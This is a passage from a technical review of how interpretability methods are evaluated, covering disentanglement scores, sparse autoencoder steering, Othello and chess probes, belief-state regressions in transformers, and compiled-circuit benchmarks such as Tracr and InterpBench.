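Every row uses the same mixtures as coordinates. The MCC rises because adding some current to a temperature coordinate hardly changes it when current nearly follows temperature. With ε = 1, the two coordinates are identical and the difference between temperature and current is lost, yet the MCC is still 0.97 at a correlation of 0.9. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the gap between separated and mixed representations also shrank as the correlation grew.

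DCI-D has the opposite problem. It fell to nearly zero for even moderate mixing, so a mixture that keeps all the information scored about the same as one that keeps none. R² stayed at 1 for every mixture that a regression can undo, as it should, but correlation between the factors also affects it. In the ε = 1 case it equals (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.95 at a correlation of 0.9, because each factor helps to predict the other.

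### Missing and surplus coordinates

A representation that contains only temperature has an MCC of 1. Adding a useless second coordinate lowers the MCC to 0.5, although neither representation contains anything about the current. This is because MCC leaves out factors that have no matching coordinate, as it does with planted features. Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent factors and removed coordinates one at a time. The MCC was still 1.0 when a single coordinate remained, while R² had fallen in proportion to the number of coordinates left, to about 0.1.

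They prove that DCI-D also tends to 1 as the data grow, because a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight in the average. In their experiment with 1,000 samples, however, DCI-D declined steadily. A likely reason is that a probe trained on limited data assigns some importance to coordinates that don't help predict the missing factor.

A representation can drop a factor without losing information if the remaining factors determine it. For example, a representation of temperature and current is complete, because temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. A representation of temperature and resistance is incomplete because it has lost the current, yet MCC is 1 for both. R² and DCI-D handled the simplest kind of redundancy well, staying near 1 when one of ten factors was the cube of another and was removed. But when a factor depended jointly on two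 others, as voltage does, both scores fell after its removal.

How much this matters depends on the ranges of the factors being multiplied. If current and resistance vary independently by about a tenth of their averages, a linear regression on the two explains more than 99% of the variance in voltage, so R² would barely fall. For a product of two independent factors that vary symmetrically around zero, a linear regression on the factors explains none of the variance.

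Sparse autoencoders have the opposite imbalance, with thousands of latents and usually only a few known properties to compare them with. Joshi and colleagues imitated this by adding surplus coordinates. In one construction, every coordinate was a linear mixture of all five factors. DCI-D should have stayed low, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Probably some of the 50 mixtures happened to consist mostly of one factor, and the probe relied on those.

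In the other construction, each factor had its own group of coordinates, none of which was sufficient alone. When there were two per factor, they were the sine and cosine of the factor's value. DCI-D correctly stayed near 1, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten. The same would happen if an autoencoder represented temperature with ten latents, each active in one of ten equal ranges. If temperatures were spread evenly, the best single latent would have a correlation of only 0.52 with temperature.

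### Pure noise

A representation made of random numbers should score zero. MCC, however, picks the best of about m chance correlations for each factor, so over n inputs the expected score for noise is about

√(2 ln m / n).

This is the formula for randomly chosen directions in the synthetic benchmarks, with the number of inputs in place of the number of dimensions. The formulas match because a correlation over n inputs is the cosine of the angle between two mean-centered lists of n numbers.

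Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when m/n is 0.5, and they advise against trusting MCC whenever m/n is above 0.1. Their formula depends on ln m / n, so it does not support a rule based on m/n.

| Coordinates m | Inputs n | m/n | Expected MCC for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

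Next to the measured scores, Joshi and colleagues print the formula's predictions for four ratios: 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68. These all match ten coordinates, so a ratio of 0.5 means only 20 inputs. The ratio seemed to determine the score because only the number of inputs changed. Activations with 4,096 dimensions and 300 inputs break the rule by a factor of more than 100, yet their noise score is close to that of ten coordinates and 100 inputs, which just satisfies the rule.

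A score of 0.83 is higher than chance would explain, even with only 20 inputs. The largest of ten chance correlations over 20 inputs averages about 0.42, and one-to-one matching cannot raise the average above that. With four inputs and two coordinates, the expected score is still only about 0.62. The 0.83 figure is therefore doubtful, although the noise floor is real. Keeping that floor below 0.1 takes more than about 200 ln m inputs for m coordinates, which is 460 inputs for ten coordinates and 1,660 for 4,096.

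Joshi and colleagues also recommend computing every score on a random representation of the same size, which works for any formula. Another remedy is to choose the best coordinate on one set of inputs and measure its correlation on another. They already compute R² in a similar way, fitting the regression and testing it on different data, and it stayed near zero for noise at every size they tried.

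### Testing each link separately

Correlated factors are a problem because a coordinate can predict a factor that it does not contain. If warm circuits draw more current, a coordinate that contains only temperature also predicts current. Among observations with the same temperature, however, it gives no further information about the current. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score based on this difference, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity).

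For each pair of a coordinate and a factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related once the values of all the other factors are fixed. The researcher lists in advance which pairs should be related, and T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the test disagrees with the list. Zero is a perfect score, but a perfect representation may get slightly more. If the tests have a false-alarm rate of α and detect real links with probability of at least β, its expected score is at most

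α × (number of links that should be absent) + (1 − β) × (number that should be present).

Yao and colleagues tested the similarity scores on simulated data with three hidden factors, using a learned representation that should contain only the first factor. They averaged the results over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

| Representation | T-MEX | R², first factor | R², second | R², third |
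|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Trained too little | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then mixed with the other two factors | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

If two links should be absent, α = 0.05 and the tests never miss a link, a perfect representation has an expected score of at most 0.10, so 0.12 is about right. The R² values are misleading, because treating a low R² on the unwanted factors as a sign of separation would favor the corrupted representation. The fully trained representation predicts those factors well only because they are related to the first one. Deliberately mixing them in made the representation predict them worse.

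Yao and colleagues used each representation to correct for the first factor while estimating the effect of one variable on another, and the error of the estimate rose with T-MEX. They found the same tendency when they used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming. Among those that were more than 80% accurate, models with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047).

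T-MEX counts links without measuring their strength, so with enough data it penalizes a coordinate that contains a trace of a second factor as much as one that mixes the two equally. It also fails on the resistor, because the temperature cannot vary once the resistance is fixed, so no test can find a link between temperature and a coordinate that records it perfectly. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX fails on both redundant factors and surplus coordinates, and that none of the scores they examined passed all four of their tests.

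### Known settings on an optical bench

Factors can also be known for a physical system. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. The five factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so their values are known for every image. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network to produce similar images from the same settings, without the noise of the real lamp and camera.

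Gamella and colleagues tested three methods. The contrastive method learns from several sets of images, each with the average of one setting shifted. Its MCC was 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. It also estimates which settings influence which others, and its graph of these influences differed from the true one by 2 arrows on simulated images and by 7.6 on average on real ones. The researchers attribute the worse results on real images to noise, since the method assumes that the settings determine the image exactly. The simulator may also leave out fine detail, so adding artificial noise to the simulated images would test this explanation more directly.

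Even the MCC of 0.89 does not show that the method separated the settings. With two uncorrelated factors, the MCC is also 0.89 when each coordinate contains half as much of the wrong factor as of the right one. The settings here were correlated, which can raise the score further.

The multiview method compares two kinds of measurement and keeps what they have in common. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, but failed to recover a filter's angle from the camera and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle. A network with the same architecture could find the angles in the images when trained with labels, so the images did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues scored the method with R² and later corrected a statement in their paper about that score. Factors that the method discards need not have an R² near zero, since they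 correlate with factors that it keeps. A fairly high R² on a discarded factor therefore does not prove that the method failed to discard it, though a high R² on the shared factors is still informative.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the settings change over time. It did badly on both real and simulated images. The average R² between a factor and its assigned coordinates was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, while the highest R² for a wrong pairing was above 0.6 on both. Real-world noise can't be the main cause, since the method also failed on simulated images. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good training settings but could not rule out poor optimisation. They also stress that only failure is informative on such a simple system, and that their test does not cover assumptions about how factors influence one another, because the computer generates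 those influences.

### Concepts that match but do not steer separately

Someone who wants to control a network needs coordinates that both follow the factors and change them one at a time. Changing the temperature coordinate, for example, should change only the temperature. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) with two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences from a grammar that sets four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations, along with probes for comparison.

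Their version of MCC avoids two of the problems above. They chose the best latent for each concept on the training sentences and measured its correlation with the concept on 1,007 test sentences, which removes the advantage of picking the best of many chance correlations. The four concepts are uncorrelated in the test sentences, so correlation between concepts doesn't raise the score of a mixed latent. Unlike the usual MCC, theirs doesn't match concepts to latents one-to-one, so two concepts may share a latent.

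Probes had clearly higher MCCs than autoencoders until the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences reached 0.9. The autoencoders had high disentanglement but low completeness, the part of DCI that measures whether a concept depends on a single coordinate. Predicting a concept well generally took about ten latents. Surplus coordinates can inflate DCI-D, so high disentanglement would be weak evidence by itself. But the models' raw activations also have far more dimensions than there are concepts, and their DCI-D was lower, so surplus coordinates are unlikely to fully explain the autoencoders' high disentanglement.

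These results suggested that changing a latent might have too little effect on its concept but would not affect the other concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested this by *steering* the model, which meant setting the best latent for a concept to five times its highest activation in the training data, decoding the result and letting the model continue. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

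Two ratios summarise the changes. *Selectivity* is a latent's effect on its own concept's value divided by the sum of its effects on the other three concepts' values. *Independence* is the same effect divided by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' latents have on that value. The table gives averages for autoencoders trained on data with little correlation between concepts. The sparse shift autoencoder is a variant that learns from differences between pairs of activations.

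| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. There are eleven concept values, so a latent that moved them all equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The latents are more selective than that, but on average their side effects still add up to more than the intended effect. Scores were much higher for some concepts, with independence as high as 1.67 for one.

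Interactions between latents do not explain the side effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 between predicted and actual changes. A "science" latent that also makes the text more positive does so by about the same amount whether or not another latent is active. Showing that two latents do not interact therefore does not show that each controls only its own concept.

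The latent that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with latents chosen for their influence on the final-layer probes. The effects became larger and slightly less selective. Setting a latent to five times its maximum takes the activations well outside their normal range, which may cause some of the side effects. Even a high correlation between a latent and a concept does not reveal these side effects.

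## Board games and hidden Markov processes, where the true state can be computed

The moves of a board game determine where every piece stands. A network trained only on lists of moves is never given the board, but a short program can compute the board after each move and supply the correct answers for a probe. A hidden Markov process generates a random sequence from a few hidden states. The sequence does not reveal the hidden state, but a program can use the sequence and the rules of the process to compute how likely each state is. In both cases the correct answers are computed from the input, as with the object counts in Huang and Chang's images, so researchers still have to show that the network represents them.

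### Two ways to label an Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games do not explain the model's accuracy.

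Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have one hidden layer, reached an error of 1.7%, compared with 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

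In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to read 99.6% of squares correctly from the same model. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. When they labelled discs black or white instead, their linear probes reached only 75%.

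A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × p.

If the activations contain m and p as directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, the colour c. If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, c is also uncorrelated with both. A linear probe can still identify empty squares, but its colour predictions for the other squares would be at chance. About 53% of squares are empty, so its expected accuracy is 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 77%. The two studies measured 75% and 80%. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply m by p, so the nonlinear probes probably computed the colour themselves from information that the model stores linearly.

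Li and colleagues' scores were correct for the labels they chose, but a low linear score on one description of the board did not show that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. Even the better Othello labels leave out some structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes* points out that the usual practice of training a separate probe for every square ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts.

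Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained the models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose moves by changing the model's activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board that differed in one square. They then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counted as two errors.

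Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the linear probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change one square, board reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change one square, board not reachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
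| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: same test, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The unreachable boards are the hardest test, because no legal game leads to them, so they cannot have appeared in training. The model still predicted legal moves for the altered boards.

Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to get this effect. They suggest that later layers may still use information from earlier, unedited layers, or that the model counteracts the edit.

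They also found evidence that the model does not rely only on the board to predict legal moves. From about move 30, a correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than a fully correct board. This held even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. A simpler rule may often be enough when few empty squares are left. Edits to the board still changed the predictions at this stage, so the model seems to use the board alongside something else.

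### Coverage and board reconstruction

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels for the board state. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same design. They scored the autoencoders on yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 such properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. They used only activations from just before White's move, so "mine" always meant white.

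A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. *Coverage* measures whether single latents match single properties:

coverage = (1 / number of properties) × the sum, over properties, of the highest F1 that any latent achieves.

*Board reconstruction* measures how well the latents together predict the board. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues list the properties that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict a property whenever any latent listed for it is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted board, excluding empty squares, averaged over positions.

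Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 2,000 of 10,000 positions. Ten latents each fire on 200 positions, with no overlap, and the knight is on f3 in 196 of each latent's 200. Each latent has a precision of 0.98, so all ten pass the rule. Another latent fires on 2,100 positions, 1,800 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.86, so the rule discards it.

| Latents in the autoencoder | Best single F1 (coverage) | F1 of the high-precision rule |
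|---|---|---|
| Only the ten narrow latents | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Only the broad latent | 0.88 | 0 |
| All eleven | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The real autoencoders resembled the first row more than the second. The table gives the best results for each method.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
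| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Board reconstruction scores are much higher than coverage scores because many latents represent a configuration of pieces, such as a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. A low coverage score therefore means that the autoencoder divides up the board differently from the researchers' list, not that it has lost information about the board. Probes scored higher than autoencoders, as they did with planted features. Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved both coverage and board reconstruction, although the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not change.

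The choice of board properties strongly affects the reconstruction score. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares. Under this rule, an autoencoder trained on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scores 0.01. Including the starting squares raises the score to 0.52, because early in a game the move number alone is enough to predict most of the board.

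For chess, they also scored properties that matter for strategy, and here the untrained network is sometimes hard to beat.

| Chess property | Linear probe F1, trained | Autoencoder coverage, trained | Autoencoder coverage, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| King in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Fork available | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
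| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly above an untrained network's 0.93, which is high because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on. The 0.52 for giving check could come from a latent that is always on, which would get that score on any property true in 35% of positions. The perfect score for check may not require the network to represent the board, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. En passant is better evidence, because the score is much higher than the untrained network's and the property depends on where the pawns stand.

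### The belief of an ideal observer

In Othello and chess, anyone who has followed the moves knows the position for certain. A hidden Markov process leaves its observer uncertain. At each step it moves between hidden states at random and emits a token, and the ideal observer keeps a probability for each state. If the row vector η holds these probabilities, then after a token x the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

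Each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One simple process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its three states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random bit next", and an observer starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came up 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now gives 2/3 to "random bit next" and 1/3 to "0 next". If the second token is also a 1, it must have been the random bit, so the observer is certain that a 0 follows. If the second token is a 0 instead, the observer gives 1/2 each to "0 next" and "1 next". The next token is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, even though the observer's beliefs about the state are different.

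Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of such processes and asked whether the activations contain these beliefs. They ran the trained model on all possible input sequences, computed the ideal observer's belief **b** for each, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector **c** that make

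**b** ≈ W**a** + **c**

as accurate as possible, where **a** is the activation. Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three tokens. The mean squared error of the regression was 0.0004 on the 64-dimensional activations of the final layer, and 0.0003 after the model's last normalisation step. The square root of 0.0004 is 0.02, so the recovered probabilities are typically off by about two percentage points.

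Whether an error is small depends on how much the beliefs vary. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs as a control, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle of possible beliefs. Its error is then about equal to the variance of the beliefs, so that variance is the natural baseline. In a second control, they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also repeated the regression at checkpoints during training, and the error fell as the model's predictions improved.

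### The fractal as seen by eye

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs of an ideal observer of Mess3 form an intricate fractal there. The same fractal appeared when Shai and colleagues plotted the output of their regression, and their result became known for that picture.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found two fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. The one in the final layer matches the ideal observer's beliefs, but the one just after the attention step has a markedly different shape. Attention produces this earlier fractal by adding up a vector for each past token, with weights that shrink with distance. Such sums easily form fractals. For example, if three vectors lie at the corners of a triangle and the weights halve at each step back, the sums trace out the Sierpinski triangle, whatever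 process generated the tokens. A fractal alone therefore shows only that the network keeps a fading memory of recent tokens. Regression can test whether the fractal also matches the ideal observer's beliefs, because it compares each activation with the belief for that particular input.

Li and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with Othello. They plotted the directions their probes used for each square and connected neighbouring squares. The plot for the trained model roughly resembled the board's grid, while the plot for an untrained network resembled a jumbled version of it.

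Mess3 also cannot be used to tell whether the regression found a separate representation of the hidden state or just the model's next-token predictions. The probability of the next token x is η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**, a linear function of the belief η. With three states and three tokens, one can usually recover the belief from these probabilities, so any model that predicts Mess3 well outputs probabilities that form a stretched copy of the fractal.

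The Random–Random–XOR process provides a better test than Mess3. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An ideal observer can have 36 beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the model's representations of these beliefs. The true distances between beliefs explained the measured distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. For Mess3, both explanations worked well.

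In this second result, no single layer contained the beliefs in linear form, and the regression succeeded only on the activations of all layers joined together. The task does not require a linear form, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves it perfectly without one. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses these representations to update its beliefs, so their work has no counterpart to the Othello edits.

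*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) later moved the test closer to ordinary language. A hidden process with eight states steers one language model as it writes text, and a second model, the student, learns from that text. Regression on the student's activations recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. The R² was only about 0.08 lower for one control model that had seen the eight states just as often. After enough text from one state, an observer can tell which state is active without knowing how the states follow one another, so the paper attributes only this difference to the student's knowledge of the transitions.

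### Readable states that may go unused

Othello also offers an early case of a state that probes can read but the model does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board state even from a single-layer Othello-GPT. Millière and Buckner review this work in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and write that shallow models do not causally use the board state, while deeper models use it in their middle layers.

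Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the same gap during training, in six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight checkpoints each. On four families of simple tasks, a linear probe read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size, starting from the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed, compared with pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random pushes. Of the other five effects, four were harmful, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was helpful. Chance alone would put about two of 48 outside that range.

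Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal, but in these data the second stage hardly ever appeared. The models did learn the tasks. The AUROC of the largest model's own answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91, so it must have come to use the information in some form. The test may have missed this because Xun edited only one layer, and edits to too few layers did not work on Othello-GPT either. The size of the push is also a problem, because in the largest model a push of length 1 went from about 26 times the typical strength of that component at step 1,000 to only about half of it by the end of training. A high AUROC for reading out the representation at step 1,000 also does not show that training created it.

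A chess study from the same year shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a language model to replace part of its written reasoning with four *latent thoughts*, activations that the model feeds back to itself as input. Kshirsagar notes that a correlation between these thoughts and the board would not show that the model's move depends on them, and tested for that dependence by replacing the thoughts. The table gives the share of legal moves on 100 positions, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

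| What the four positions contain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| The same average vector every time | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| A padding token | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model plays about as well when random vectors replace the thoughts, so its collapse when zeros replace them probably comes from an input unlike any in training. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the thoughts are essential.

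The latent thoughts also contained little about the board. Kshirsagar used a method that translates activations into the words the model is likely to produce. He first checked it on written chess reasoning, where it identified the next piece mentioned about 94% of the time. On the latent thoughts, its output was close to noise. Thoughts from different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, both before and after reinforcement learning.

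This second finding is less secure than the first. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of their length, and a probe trained on the board might find something in that difference. All the results come from one training run per model. The replacement test does not depend on what a probe might find. The model made just as many legal moves with a fixed vector, which contains no information about the current board.

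## Transformers with circuits built in

Researchers can know in advance which parts of a network track a state by writing the mechanism first and then producing weights that carry it out. With an Othello network, a program can compute the correct board after every move, but that does not show which parts of the network track it.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, for example to check whether the letter there is an x. The compiler turns it into an MLP block, the part of a layer that also processes each position separately. A select-aggregate operation, which selects positions and averages a value over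 them, becomes an attention head.

The main example computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages these values up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps.

1. Turn the program into a graph that shows which results each operation needs.
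2. List the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the activations, perpendicular to those of every other variable.
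6. Write out the weight matrices.

The example compiles to a network with 14-dimensional activations. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the "is it an x" variable and one holds the answer. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and exist only because a transformer alternates attention layers and MLPs.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition. A method that only picked out the nonzero components could find the circuit in a compiled network but be useless on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. This creates superposition, but components that were entirely zero stay zero.

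### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench keeps the compiled circuits but trains new networks to implement them. Gupta and colleagues assign each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one, then make the same interchange intervention in both. In the example above, they might run both networks on "xacx" but copy in the "is it an x" variable from a run on "aaaa". The compiled network then outputs zeros, and training penalises the new network if its output differs.

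This training never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so they may come to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 using a single component, A. Suppose A outputs 3x, but B outputs x and C outputs −x. B and C cancel, so the network's answers are right. Copying A's output from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1 gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, as it should. Copying B's output instead gives 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9, when the answer should still be 5 because B is outside the circuit.

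*Strict* interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this second kind of error. It replaces components outside the circuit with their values from other inputs and penalises any departure from the correct output. A third penalty keeps the network accurate when there is no intervention. Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 networks in their main evaluation until it passed both kinds of intervention on every validation input. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

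Without the strict step, replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with those from another input often changed the output. With the strict step, these swaps had little effect, and in the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. Setting outside components to zero still affected the output, because the strict step allows a component to make the same contribution for every input. Swapping preserves that contribution but zeroing removes it, so the known circuit is correct only for certain interventions.

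### Scoring a ranking of edges

Circuit discovery methods usually work with *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. They estimate each edge's importance by *ablation*, replacing the value it carries with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from another input. Each edge is either inside or outside the known circuit, and the AUROC is the share of pairs, with one edge from each group, in which the edge inside the circuit has the higher estimated importance.

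*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies a compiled network small enough to work through. The network also computes the share of x's, and its four active parts (input, MLP, attention head and output) have six possible edges. The importances below are invented.

| Edge | Importance | In the circuit, resample ablation | In the circuit, zero ablation |
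|---|---|---|---|
| Attention → output | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| MLP → attention | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Input → output | 0.3 | no | no |
| Input → MLP | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| MLP → output | 0.1 | no | no |
| Input → attention | 0.0 | no | yes |

The resampling labels put three edges inside the circuit and three outside, which makes nine pairs. Only one pair, input → MLP and input → output, is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the zero-ablation labels, the same importances give the right order for five of eight pairs, an AUROC of 0.63.

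The labels differ because the edge from the input to the attention head carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them unchanged, while zero ablation removes them. An earlier study had labelled the edges by zero ablation but tested methods that use or approximate resampling, and none fully recovered the circuits. When Miller and colleagues matched the labels to the methods and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled networks.

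Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks.

| Method | How it estimates importance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Works backwards from the output, ablating edges one at a time and dropping those that matter little | Best |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Estimates the effect of ablation from gradients at several points between the original and replacement values | Statistically level with ACDC |
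| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns a mask that removes as many edges as possible while preserving the output | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns the same kind of mask for whole components | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates the effect of ablation from a single gradient | Poor |

Earlier tests on a handful of circuits had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but the larger collection did (p ≈ 0.0004). However, the ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had kept training until the networks passed every intervention. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, although one of them, EAP-IG, still did well.

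### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

For an ordinary language model, nobody has the labels. Researchers instead ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the rest still behaves like the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt. C is the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. If m is 3 for the full network, −1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, then f = 3/4.

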